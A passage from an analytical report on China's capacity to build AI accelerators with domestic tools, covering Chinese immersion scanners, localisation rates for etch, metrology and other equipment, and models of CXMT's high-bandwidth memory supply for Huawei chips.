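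Among the main subsystems, evidence of a Chinese substitute good enough for immersion is weakest for the laser. China could work around this for a while by stockpiling foreign lasers, since enough for 25 scanners would be a small purchase. Engineers might also be able to salvage lasers from ASML machines that failed for other reasons. But scanners using these lasers would not meet the all-domestic standard.

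### Why parts limit output

Tom's Hardware's first article and TrendForce both relay reports that delays at local suppliers slowed production in 2026, and they discuss the critical parts from Japan separately. Tom's Hardware's later article on toolmakers' roadmaps combines the two points, so the delays seem to involve the imported parts. If the first account is right, buying more parts from Japan would not have raised output in 2026.

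None of the reports names the late suppliers, but parts are a plausible bottleneck. A company with $1 billion in capital and engineers from at least two scanner teams should be able to assemble more than one machine every ten weeks. But it cannot finish a machine without every part, so the slowest supplier limits its output. If ten suppliers each independently have a 90% chance of delivering on time, all ten will be on time only 35% of the time.

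Some of these parts also take a very long time to make. Nikkei reports that Zeiss needs a year to produce the optical system for ASML's newest EUV machine. If a Chinese immersion lens also takes a year, work on most of the lenses for the 2027 scanners had to begin in 2026, when suppliers were already struggling to equip five machines. Immersion optics are simpler than EUV optics, but a new supplier will probably reject many of its first lenses, and making five a year gives it little practice.

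The delays suggest that Aishengna is trying to use Chinese parts where it can. Nikkei reports that two component suppliers, Gopptix and Fortune Precision, are enlarging their plants next to SMIC's in Beijing.

### From five machines to 20

ASML shipped its first immersion scanner, the XT:1250i, in 2004. The NXT:1950i followed about five years later, and the NXT:1980Di, which China later imported in large numbers for 7 nm-class work, came six years after that. ASML had been selling dry 193 nm scanners since 1998, so it already had a supply chain for the lasers, the stages and much of the optics when it moved to immersion. Aishengna has to build most of that supply chain while it quadruples production, because SMEE hardly sold any dry 193 nm machines. But its engineers know which design works and have hundreds of ASML scanners in Chinese fabs to study.

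If Aishengna made 20 immersion scanners in 2027, it would still be the world's second-largest producer by number, behind ASML. Nikon, the only other company that sells them, delivered 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, which would add about 39 machines a year, nearly twice Aishengna's target.

Twenty machines would replace about 6% of China's imported fleet of 340. If each had the output of the slower tool in the earlier calculation, about two-fifths that of a modern ASML scanner, they would make up for the loss of only about 2.4% of the fleet's capacity a year.

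Chinese scanners could matter more for AI chips alone, since seven of the slower tools could expose all the logic wafers for Huawei's 2026 target. TrendForce expects cost and competitiveness to be the main obstacles once Chinese scanners are in mass production, but these matter less when the state is willing to pay for the chips. If Aishengna meets its targets, it will have built about 25 machines by the end of 2027, and an even split would give SMIC eight. That might be a large enough number, but many of the scanners would have arrived only that year, and qualifying one for production can take many months. They would also need an overlay error of no more than a few nanometres, and nobody has published evidence that they can achieve it.

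## Gaps in other tools, from market shares and tenders

Even if Aishengna's scanners work well, an all-domestic fab would still need Chinese versions of every other tool on the line. Most of the evidence about those tools comes from market shares, purchase tenders, company accounts and customs records. These show what fabs buy, which is only loosely related to whether the tools can make a 7 nm-class chip.

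### What localisation rates measure

A localisation rate is the Chinese-made share of the equipment that fabs in China buy or use. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) cites the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA) for a rate of 35% in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. Yole Group, a French market-research firm, gives a rate of 23.2% for the same year, up from 8% in 2021, in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*.

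The two rates measure different things, according to *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean trade newspaper article. Chinese tools accounted for about 23% of what fabs spent on new equipment in 2025, and for 35% of installed tools. These shares imply that the average Chinese tool costs slightly more than half as much as the average foreign one.

The 35% probably covers only tools installed during the year, although the article describes it as equipment already in the fabs. If it covered every tool, and the number of tools in the fabs grew by a fifth in 2025, 85% of the new ones would have had to be Chinese. Chinese tools made up only 23% of spending, so each would have had to cost about a twentieth as much as a foreign tool, which isn't believable.

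Neither rate is a good guide to advanced chips, because most purchases are for older processes. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* finds the fastest progress in equipment for mature and specialty chips, while leading-edge fabs still import most of theirs. A rate for a whole tool family can also hide a gap in a type that advanced processes need. Chinese firms had 9.8% of the world market for deposition tools in 2025, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). But in atomic layer deposition, the most precise kind, CSET put their 2024 share below 1%.

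CSET warns against using market shares to judge specific capabilities. Its data come from revenue that companies report, so they exclude any tool that a conglomerate builds for its own fabs, as Huawei might. CSET also assigns tools to countries by who owns the toolmaker, so much of China's 35% share of the world market for dry resist strippers in 2024 belongs to Mattson, an American firm that a Beijing state company bought in 2016.

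Tenders are more specific than market shares because they can name the tool, the supplier and the required performance. The specification in SMEE's government contract showed that a supposed 28 nm-class scanner was a much coarser KrF machine. But a tender shows only that somebody ordered a tool, and a fab working on a sensitive process has good reason not to publish one.

AMEC, a Shanghai maker of etchers, had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to company figures in China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). The total doesn't show how many of the chambers were etching the critical layers of advanced chips.

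Customs data can be misleading because toolmakers ship from several countries. KrASIA reports that China's direct imports of chip tools from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Yet the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, each made more than 30% of their fiscal 2025 sales in China, and their combined sales there were several times $2 billion. Much of their equipment reaches China through Southeast Asia.

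### Tool families compared

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order, so a fab's output depends on its scarcest type of tool. A line with 95% Chinese tools still makes no all-domestic chips if the only machines that can implant its transistors are American.

| Tool or material | Chinese share in 2025, CSIA | Chinese share in 2025, Yole Group | Main Chinese makers | Foreign leader | Most advanced reported use |
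|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Etching | over 40% | over 30%, with cleaning | Naura, AMEC | Lam Research | 14 nm-class production; 7 nm-class tests |
| Deposition and furnaces | over 40% | over 30% | Naura, Piotech | Applied Materials | 28 nm-class production |
| Cleaning | – | over 30%, with etching | Naura, ACM Research | SCREEN | 28 nm-class order |
| Polishing | – | over 30% | Hwatsing | Applied Materials | In use at SMIC; process not disclosed |
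| Inspection and metrology | 25% | about 12% | Skyverse, Jingce | KLA | Not disclosed |
| Coater-developers | – | about 12% | Kingsemi | Tokyo Electron | 28 nm-class capability; production use unclear |
| Ion implanters | – | about 12% | Kingstone, CETC | Applied Materials; Axcelis for high energy | Not disclosed |
| Immersion photoresist | – | under 1% (from Tom's Hardware) | Nata, Xuzhou B&C | JSR and other Japanese firms | Little volume |

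The two sets of rates also differ for lithography, at 18% and under 5%. Most Chinese lithography tools are for packaging or older chips, so they probably add much more to a count of machines than to total spending.

### Etching, deposition and cleaning

Of China's domestic chipmaking tools, etchers are the closest to use on advanced logic. In December 2025, two sources told Reuters that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, was testing etchers on SMIC's 7 nm-class line after successfully deploying them at 14 nm, according to an extract on SoylentNews. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), a policy-journal essay that draws heavily on unnamed industry sources, goes further, calling Naura's tools a cornerstone of multipatterning at advanced Chinese fabs. The Reuters account is more useful because it is more specific about the stage the tools had reached.

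New etch and deposition tools normally take 18 to 24 months to qualify on a leading-edge line, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking tools*. If Naura's tests began in late 2025 and its etchers pass, they would be ready for 7 nm-class production by the end of 2027.

Claims about AMEC's etchers vary. In January 2026 TrendForce relayed a report that AMEC's 5 nm-class etcher had entered validation at TSMC. A few weeks later, China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) said the company's etchers were reportedly in use on 5 nm production lines. American Affairs mentions reports that TSMC stopped using Chinese tools in its 2 nm fabs in 2025.

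Naura supplies more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm-class lines, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*. Of all deposition tools, Chinese firms sold least of those for atomic layer deposition in 2024. This process builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and fabs use it to make the thin walls in spacer multipatterning, so a country without EUV depends on it heavily. Piotech supplies some of these tools to the memory maker YMTC, but it is unknown how uniform the films from Chinese tools are at 7 nm-class dimensions.

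Analysts cited by Reuters estimate that China is about 50% self-sufficient in cleaning and resist-removal tools. Hua Hong has placed a large order with ACM Research for cleaning tools for its 28 nm-class lines, according to *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews that relays a TrendForce report.

### Inspection and metrology

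A fab can process wafers without measuring them, but it will waste many. KLA sells inspection and metrology tools, and its large revenue in China suggests that fabs there still rely on it.

Optical inspection tools light up the wafer and compare each die with its neighbours. They can cover a wafer quickly, but the smallest defects scatter too little light to stand out. Electron-beam tools can resolve features a few nanometres wide and can find some broken connections below the surface, which charge up differently under the beam. But they are very slow. A tool that recorded 100 million pixels a second, each 5 nm across, would need almost 11 months to cover one wafer. Fabs therefore use optical tools to find suspicious spots and electron beams to examine a small sample.

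Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and divides one etching step among 20 chambers. If one chamber begins shedding particles that ruin every wafer it processes, an inspection the next day limits the loss to about 33 wafers. If nobody notices until the finished dies fail their tests four months later, the fab will have lost 4,000 wafers.

Overlay metrology measures the misalignment between two exposures by comparing marks printed in each. The fab uses the result to decide whether to strip the resist and print again, and to correct the scanner before the next batch. Errors in the measurement carry over into the correction. If a scanner has an overlay error of 2.5 nm and the measurement has an independent error of 0.5 nm, the combined error is √(2.5² + 0.5²), or 2.55 nm. A measurement error of 2 nm would raise it to 3.2 nm. An early Chinese scanner would need especially good metrology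 to correct its inaccuracy.

Film metrology tools usually shine light on the wafer and calculate the film's thickness from how much is reflected at each wavelength. In spacer patterning, the film narrows every second gap from both sides, so a film that is 1 nm too thick makes these gaps 2 nm too narrow. A fab that measures the film right after depositing it can adjust the process for the next wafer. Otherwise, it may not discover the error until the chips short-circuit.

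Poor measurement also slows learning. Suppose each round of process changes removes a tenth of the fatal defects, so that seven rounds roughly halve them. Seven rounds in sequence take about ten months if inspection shows the result of each change after six weeks, but nearly five years if engineers have to wait eight months for finished chips. They could try several changes at once, but would then find it harder to tell which one had helped.

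Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 0.14 defects per cm² for SMIC's 7 nm-class process. This is roughly twice TSMC's level on its 5 and 6 nm processes, but about half the roughly 0.28 implied by Epoch AI's assumed phone-chip yield. For a 400 mm² die, the simple yield formula gives 57% at 0.14 defects per cm² and 33% at 0.28. SMIC presumably reached its current level with help from foreign inspection tools. A line without those tools would probably start with more defects and take longer to remove them.

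American Affairs claims that Chinese metrology tools work well with multipatterning, but it doesn't name a tool model or a fab. Yole Group still describes high-end inspection and metrology as dependent on foreign vendors. Inspection and metrology tools seem the most likely of all non-lithography tools to limit the yield of an all-domestic line.

### Coater-developers

A coater-developer, or track, spreads photoresist on the wafer, bakes it, passes it to the scanner, and bakes and develops it after exposure. The fab connects the track to the scanner, so the slower machine limits the throughput of both. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the market in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese maker Kingsemi has reached the 28 nm class and is working on 14 nm.

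A scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour needs a new wafer every 13 seconds. Each wafer spends several minutes in the track, so the track has to process many wafers in parallel. ChinaTechNews' *Hefei Kaiyue Deploys Flagship 12-Inch Coater-Developer to Advance Lithography Self-Reliance* (2026) describes a Chinese track with up to 24 spin-coating chambers, 80 thermal units and a peak rate of 300 wafers an hour. At that rate, each wafer can spend at most 288 seconds in the chambers and 16 minutes in the thermal units. If half the chambers were out of service, the track could process only 150 wafers an hour. That would slow down a modern ASML scanner, but it would still be enough for a Chinese scanner that processes 105 wafers an hour.

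Consistency is harder to achieve than speed. Exposure releases acid in the resist, and the next bake lets the acid change the resist's solubility. If the bake is too late or too hot, the acid spreads and the lines change width. If a resist's line width shifts by 2 nm per degree, a half-degree difference between two thermal units changes the width by 1 nm. Hefei Kaiyue's new track is for immersion as well as older lithography. The company has delivered one to a major Chinese memory company, but no production results are public.

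### Ion implanters

High-current implanters deliver large doses of ions at low energy, for instance to the contacts at either end of a transistor. High-energy implanters deliver much smaller doses but drive the ions deeper, to form the wells that isolate groups of transistors.

The time a wafer needs under the beam is

time = dose × wafer area × charge per ion ÷ beam current

Delivering a dose of 10¹⁵ ions per cm² to a 300 mm wafer takes about 11 seconds with a 10 milliamp beam and nearly two minutes with a 1 milliamp beam, so making the contacts quickly requires a high current. A well might need only a hundredth of that dose, which the weaker beam would deliver in about a second. High current is difficult to combine with low energy, because slow ions of the same charge push each other apart and spread the beam.

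A fab without high-energy ion implanters could partly compensate by using triply charged ions. These gain three times as much energy as singly charged ions from the same voltage, so a 300-kilovolt machine could reach 900 kiloelectronvolts, though with a weaker beam. For AI logic, a shortage of good high-current machines would probably do more damage than a shortage of high-energy ones.

Public market data combine the two types. Chinese firms gained 2.8 percentage points of the world implanter market in 2025, their largest gain in any tool category, after losing share over the previous five years. Yole Group still describes implantation as challenging and lists high-energy implantation among the technologies Chinese firms are developing.

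### Immersion photoresist

Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for immersion resist, according to Tom's Hardware, while four Japanese companies hold 72.5% of the wider market for 193 nm resists. The Chinese company Nata built a production line for 25 tonnes of 193 nm resist a year and later expanded it to 50. Nata passed a customer's qualification in 2020, but its 2024 revenue from these resists was just over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), according to China Daily.

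AI chips need little resist. Huawei's 2026 target for logic dies would take about 80,000 wafers at a 25% yield. If each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures and each coating uses 2 millilitres, the total is 6,400 litres, or roughly six tonnes. Nata's line could in principle supply several times that, so the obstacle must be quality. A trace of metal or a change between batches can ruin a fine pattern, and a fab that switches resists has to retune each layer that uses the new one.

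Xuzhou B&C, another Chinese supplier, says its immersion resists cover 45 to 28 nm and could extend to 14 nm. Its chairman expects China to need another five years to mass-produce its most important advanced resists. Stockpiling would help only temporarily, because resist usually expires within about a year. If Japan stopped all exports, immersion lithography could stop even if the scanners still worked.

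### Government pressure to buy Chinese tools

Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) cited three people who said companies seeking approval to build or expand a fab must show, through their tenders, that at least half of the equipment is Chinese. One source said officials prefer a much higher share and eventually want 100%. The government hasn't published the rule, and according to American Affairs it is probably unwritten guidance. Many later articles treat it as an established requirement but add little independent evidence.

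SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that officials can make exceptions for the most advanced lines because suitable Chinese tools don't exist. Those lines matter most for AI chips. According to American Affairs, the guidance applies mainly to memory and older logic. A fab could also reach 50% with Chinese etchers, furnaces and cleaners while importing every scanner and inspection tool.

The pressure still gives toolmakers practice on working production lines, which they had lacked. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC and other fabs had rarely given Chinese suppliers a chance before the American restrictions of 2023. China also subsidises up to 15% of the price of domestic tools, according to VietNamNet, and TrendForce reports a goal of 70% Chinese equipment for mature processes by 2027.

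Earlier targets are a reason for caution. A government-backed 2015 roadmap, quoted in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, called for half of China's 90 nm lithography machines to be domestic before 2020, but SMEE's 90 nm-class scanner has hardly sold.

### Claims of an all-Chinese line

The best-known claim concerns YMTC, which makes NAND flash, the memory used for storage. In 2025, DIGITIMES's *YMTC to pilot fully China-made NAND line in 2025* cited supply-chain sources who said a line built entirely with Chinese tools would begin trial runs that year. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Morgan Stanley put YMTC's use of domestic tools at 45%, and that it was unclear where the company could get Chinese scanners.

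*China's YMTC aims for fully local chip production, but can it deliver?* (NewMaxx, 2025) is a repost of a DIGITIMES item about a target of 100% domestic tools for YMTC's third fab. American Affairs wrote in 2026 that YMTC already had a fully domestic line for advanced NAND, but gave no details to confirm it. Tom's Hardware reported that the third fab had passed 50% domestic tools but still relied on imported lithography. By November 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reported a 70% target and continued foreign dependence for advanced NAND. Even a fully domestic NAND line would be weak evidence about AI logic, because modern NAND gains density by stacking layers and can use coarser lithography than advanced logic.

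No company has publicly demonstrated an all-Chinese logic line at 28 nm or below. Aishengna's immersion scanners were only entering validation in July 2026, so a 28 nm-class line using them could have been experimental at most. An essay in American Affairs predicts that a Huawei-linked fab in Shenzhen will test a full set of domestic tools for 7 nm, many from SiCarrier. According to the same essay, nobody has verified SiCarrier's customers or revenue, and Huawei's fabs use some ASML scanners.

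### Whether old or imported tools would suffice

A fab can manage without the best version of every tool by running a slower implanter for longer, inspecting fewer wafers, or accepting a lower yield. Industry sources cited by Index.vn say that nearly every tool, material and component now has a Chinese version, although these are less durable and reliable than foreign ones. If so, an all-domestic line might be possible well before Chinese toolmakers catch up, but it would produce less. An older Chinese tool meets the all-domestic condition as long as its critical parts are Chinese.

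China bought more than $42 billion of chip tools from Japan between 2020 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and many of them will work for years. If imports were cut off, a fab would be more likely to combine Chinese scanners with foreign inspection tools it already owns than to run a purely Chinese line. Its chips would be made in China but not with an all-domestic toolchain, and output would decline as spare parts ran out.

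Moving a foreign company's production to China wouldn't necessarily change that. A representative of a German firm told City News Service that it was developing an "only-for-China" system. Such a system might count as local in a tender and still contain German parts. The same problem affects Chinese brands, since localisation rates count finished machines regardless of where their parts come from. According to VietNamNet, China's national chip fund recently put 2 billion yuan into research on core parts for etchers and lithography systems, which suggests that even China's strongest toolmakers still import some core parts.

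## High-bandwidth memory, from supply models

An Ascend 950DT needs two logic dies and four stacks of HBM. At the yields estimated earlier, one SMIC wafer provides the logic for 25 of these accelerators. One CXMT memory wafer provides the HBM for only about four. Memory is therefore the tighter limit on Huawei's output, and an all-domestic toolchain would probably need more scanner time for memory than for logic.

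### How manufacturers build a stack

HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, which stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor. A memory fab uses the same kinds of tools as a logic fab, including immersion scanners. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies because they need room for vertical connections and a much wider interface, so fewer fit on a wafer.

The fab etches thousands of narrow, deep holes into the silicon. Deposition tools line each hole with an insulator, a barrier layer and a thin seed of copper, and a plating tool fills the rest with copper. The filled holes are called through-silicon vias. A wafer is too thick to stack, so the plant glues it to a carrier and grinds away its back until only about 50 micrometres remain and the ends of the vias are exposed. It then adds solder bumps, removes the carrier, and saws the wafer into dies.

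The dies go on top of a base die that holds the control circuits. In one stacking method, a bonder presses and heats each die in turn, with a film of glue underneath. In the other, a machine places all the dies, melts all their solder bumps at once and fills the gaps with resin. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) note in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that it is still debatable which method CXMT uses. In both, heat can crack or warp the thin dies, and one bad joint can ruin the whole stack, including the good dies.

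Wang and colleagues model CXMT's yield for HBM3 stacks of eight dies as 35% for the memory dies and 70% for stacking. The number of good stacks from a wafer is then

good stacks per wafer = dies per wafer × die yield × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack

CXMT has not published the size of its HBM dies. If they are about 120 mm², similar to foreign ones, 528 fit on a wafer and 185 of them work. The working dies make 23 stacks, of which 16 survive. Each stack holds 24 gigabytes, so the wafer provides about 390 gigabytes of usable HBM. Without tests to remove bad dies before stacking, only about one stack in 4,400 would contain only good dies.

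Yield falls as stacks get taller. A 70% yield for eight-layer stacks means that each layer succeeds 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of 12-layer stacks would work, and a wafer would provide 16% less usable memory than it would in eight-layer stacks. Wang and colleagues report that thermal stress, cracking and warping get worse in taller stacks, so the true loss is probably greater.

### Epoch AI's supply model

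Epoch AI starts with the number of wafers CXMT allots to HBM each month, which rises from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for supply. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei.

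An accelerator is finished about five months after its wafer is started, so accelerators finished in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. The table shows the estimated number of wafers started in that period, assuming that starts grew from zero at the end of 2024 and rise steadily between the year-end figures.

| Year of finished chips | CXMT's HBM wafers per month at year end | CXMT wafers started in time | Huawei's supply, including XMC |
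|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 106,000 | 90,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 385,000 | 308,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 726,000 | 544,000 |

Epoch AI says its two timing assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four. If CXMT started 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2026 and finished them immediately, it would process 360,000 that year.

The model's result for 2026 is 240,000 950DTs, or about 121,000 H100e. With four stacks in each and 20% packaging losses, making these requires 1.2 million stacks, or about 13 per Huawei wafer. That is below the 16 in the worked example, so the model doesn't depend on unusually good yields.

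The model's result for 2028 is just under 1 million H100e. In the model, Huawei's main chip that year is the Ascend 960, which has 288 gigabytes of memory and roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100. A million of these would need about 12 times as much memory as the 240,000 950DTs, but Huawei's wafer supply grows only sixfold. Each wafer would therefore have to provide about twice as much usable memory, through better yields or denser dies.

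The 960 also needs faster memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the bandwidth of the 960DT, the chip's high-end version, as 9.6 terabytes per second. If the chip has eight stacks, each must deliver 1.2 terabytes per second, about the speed of the newer HBM3E standard.

Epoch AI's figure for 2030, 12 to 18 million H100e, is a rough calculation based on optimistic assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that China will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, compared with the 1.4 million that some analysts estimate, and use 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei will put all the memory it gets into the Ascend 980. That chip has no published specifications, so Epoch AI assumes it will have four times the H100's arithmetic speed but only 384 gigabytes of memory.

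Much of the growth comes from that last assumption, which gives each gigabyte three times as much compute as in the 960. At the 960's ratio, the same memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100e. If DRAM production were also 1.4 million wafers a month, the range would fall to about 3 to 4 million. The 2030 figure also assumes that Chinese fabs can make the extra logic.

All these totals are for Huawei alone. In 2028 other Chinese designers would receive 35% of CXMT's HBM. If they got as much compute per unit of HBM as Huawei, China's total from Chinese HBM would be nearly 1.5 million H100e.

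### Earlier forecasts and the news since

SemiAnalysis's 2025 forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs assumed about 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026, while Epoch AI's model implies about 1.4 million. Both forecasts come to between 32 and 34 million gigabytes of total memory, because the 910C uses 16-gigabyte stacks and the 950DT uses 24-gigabyte stacks. As with the counts for 2025, the two forecasts aren't independent.

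SemiAnalysis underestimated CXMT's growth in ordinary DRAM. In 2025 it expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. By June 2026 Wang and colleagues, writing for the same firm, expected 350,000 by the end of 2026 and 500,000 by the end of 2028. Morgan Stanley also thinks 500,000 is possible by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). HBM has not kept pace. Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM accounted for only 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 monthly wafers at the end of 2025.

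CXMT has good commercial reasons to keep that share small. Ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and, during the current shortage, higher margins. Wang and colleagues found no HBM project in CXMT's IPO prospectus, but they still expect the government to push the company towards HBM.

If such pressure led CXMT to allocate half of its expected 350,000 wafers a month to HBM, it would make about 34 million stacks a year even at the poor yields in the worked example, enough for nearly 7 million 950DTs. DRAM wafers themselves are therefore not scarce, but CXMT would need many more tools to form vias and stack dies. SemiAnalysis said in 2025 that CXMT had not yet installed them.

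News from late 2026 suggests that production is behind the model. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, written after CXMT's results of 30 October, concludes that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report, cites a source who expected CXMT to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. CXMT's yields were only 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, and in tests its HBM3E performed closer to HBM3. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, gives the same yields, probably from the same report.

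The sources don't make clear what the 20 to 30% yields measure. If they already account for bad memory dies, they look encouraging next to the 25% that Wang and colleagues model for HBM3, which is easier to make. If they are only the share of assembled stacks that work, and 35% of the dies were good to begin with, the overall yield is 7 to 10%.

Wang and colleagues also thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and move straight to HBM3E, in which case it may have made little HBM for sale in 2026. Huawei has not disclosed who makes the 950DT's memory, which it calls HiZQ 2.0, according to Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, so the chip's existence doesn't show that CXMT is supplying it. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to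 take on Nvidia*. That is two-thirds of Epoch AI's figure for 950DTs with Chinese HBM, but the data centre is still under construction, so the plan doesn't show that CXMT is supplying the memory either.

Huawei's reported statements to customers point to a memory shortage. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report that Huawei told some customers the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and that it asked some to find the memory themselves.

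A delay would affect the early years most. If CXMT's HBM ramp is six months behind Epoch AI's schedule, the wafers available for 2026 fall by two-thirds, leaving enough for about 80,000 950DTs instead of 240,000. The supply for 2028 falls by only a quarter, to roughly 750,000 H100e for Huawei. The 2026 figure of 240,000 now looks too high, but the 2028 figure is still plausible if yields improve.

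XMC's contribution is small and uncertain. A tenth of CXMT's wafers at the end of 2026 would be 3,000 a month, which is the planned capacity of XMC's HBM line. Tom's Hardware reports that the line has been under construction since early 2024 and has no confirmed production. Without XMC, Huawei's 2026 supply would be about 12% lower.

CXMT's new packaging plant in Shanghai is due by the end of 2026, and Tom's Hardware gives its capacity as 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all the wafers CXMT is expected to allot to HBM at that point. If it is a finished stack, a year's output would equip only about 72,000 950DTs after packaging losses.

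### Chinese-made memory on foreign tools

Because CXMT relies on imported machines, nearly all the memory in these models is Chinese-made but not all-domestic. *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) describes access to advanced tools as the bottleneck for CXMT's expansion. SemiAnalysis reports that CXMT can still buy leading tools from Japan for making vias. The United States restricts the newest bonders, but SemiAnalysis thinks CXMT can manage with older, slower ones.

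Chinese companies at least nominally make tools for much of the work specific to HBM. The table's information on foreign makers and export controls comes from Epoch AI's review of chip-stacking tools.

| Step | Leading foreign makers | Export-controlled? | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Partly | AMEC, Naura |
| Lining and filling vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes | Naura, ACM Research |
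| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions | Hwatsing |
| Temporary bonding to a carrier | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No | No established maker |
| Direct copper bonding of dies | Besi, Applied Materials | No | Naura (unveiled in March 2026) |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No | Skyverse, Jingce |

These steps should be easier for Chinese toolmakers than advanced lithography. Vias are micrometres wide, so they can be placed much less precisely than the features on an advanced logic chip. But nobody has published yields for an HBM line that uses only Chinese tools, and small losses add up across a stack. If a machine cracked 3% more dies at each of eight layers, about a fifth of the stacks would be lost.

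Loose controls may also have slowed the switch to Chinese tools. Plants that can import a proven bonder have little reason to risk expensive dies on an unproven Chinese one. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines for direct copper bonding of dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. If foreign suppliers withdrew, China would still have the machines it had imported but could not buy more from them.

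Chinese tools can also contain foreign parts. 이 and 설 report in *中 CXMT 추격에 韓 반도체 폭락…소부장은 '수주 기회'↑* that the Korean firm TCK makes silicon carbide parts for the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, which supplies them to CXMT. Some are focus rings, which surround the wafer in an etcher and wear out in use. CXMT also buys Korean probe cards, which make electrical contact with the dies during testing, and has ordered Korean test machines. This test equipment matters for HBM because a plant that cannot find bad dies will build them into stacks.

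CXMT announced a new investment of 34.9 billion yuan in 2026, including 22.4 billion for equipment. 이 and 설 cite an analyst who expects most of the equipment money to go to Chinese toolmakers.

### What an all-domestic line might supply

China currently appears to make no HBM with an all-domestic toolchain. No company is known to run a modern DRAM line without foreign lithography scanners, and the first Chinese immersion scanners reportedly contain critical Japanese parts.

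The supply from a future line depends mainly on its scanners. Suppose CXMT had eight Chinese immersion scanners, about a third of what Aishengna hopes to have built by the end of 2027, and each matched the slower tool in the earlier throughput calculation. Together they would make 3.7 million passes a year. The number of immersion passes CXMT's DRAM needs isn't public, but 20 per wafer is a reasonable guess, which gives 184,000 wafers a year. If Chinese tools halved the overall HBM yield to about 12%, each wafer would provide eight good stacks, for a total of about 1.5 million. That is enough for 300,000 950DTs, or 150,000 H100e.

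The estimate ranges from about 30,000 H100e, with 40 exposures per wafer and a 5% yield, to about 400,000, with 15 exposures and CXMT's modelled yield on foreign tools. All three cases assume that the scanners can print CXMT's DRAM at all. Tom's Hardware reports that the analysis firm TechInsights measured lines as narrow as 14.8 nm in CXMT's current process, and nobody has shown that a Chinese scanner has the overlay accuracy for such a pattern.

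DRAM chips made on an older process would be easier to print but would hold much less data. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company reportedly backed by Huawei, is building a 28 nm DRAM line. Epoch AI lists it among the firms likely to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, but the memory analyst Jim Handy told Tom's Hardware that he doubts a 28 nm line could make HBM. The first HBM, in 2015, held 1 gigabyte per stack, so even if the line succeeded, HBM made on a process of that age might be of little use for modern accelerators.

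On these assumptions, a 950DT's memory takes about three times as much scanner time as its logic. At the yields expected on foreign tools, each 950DT needs about 1.6 scanner passes for its logic (40 passes per wafer, which supplies 25 accelerators) and five for its HBM (20 passes per wafer, which supplies four). A government trying to make as many 950DTs as possible with a few Chinese scanners should therefore send most of the scanners to CXMT, provided the scanners can print both logic and memory.

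### Low-power memory as a substitute

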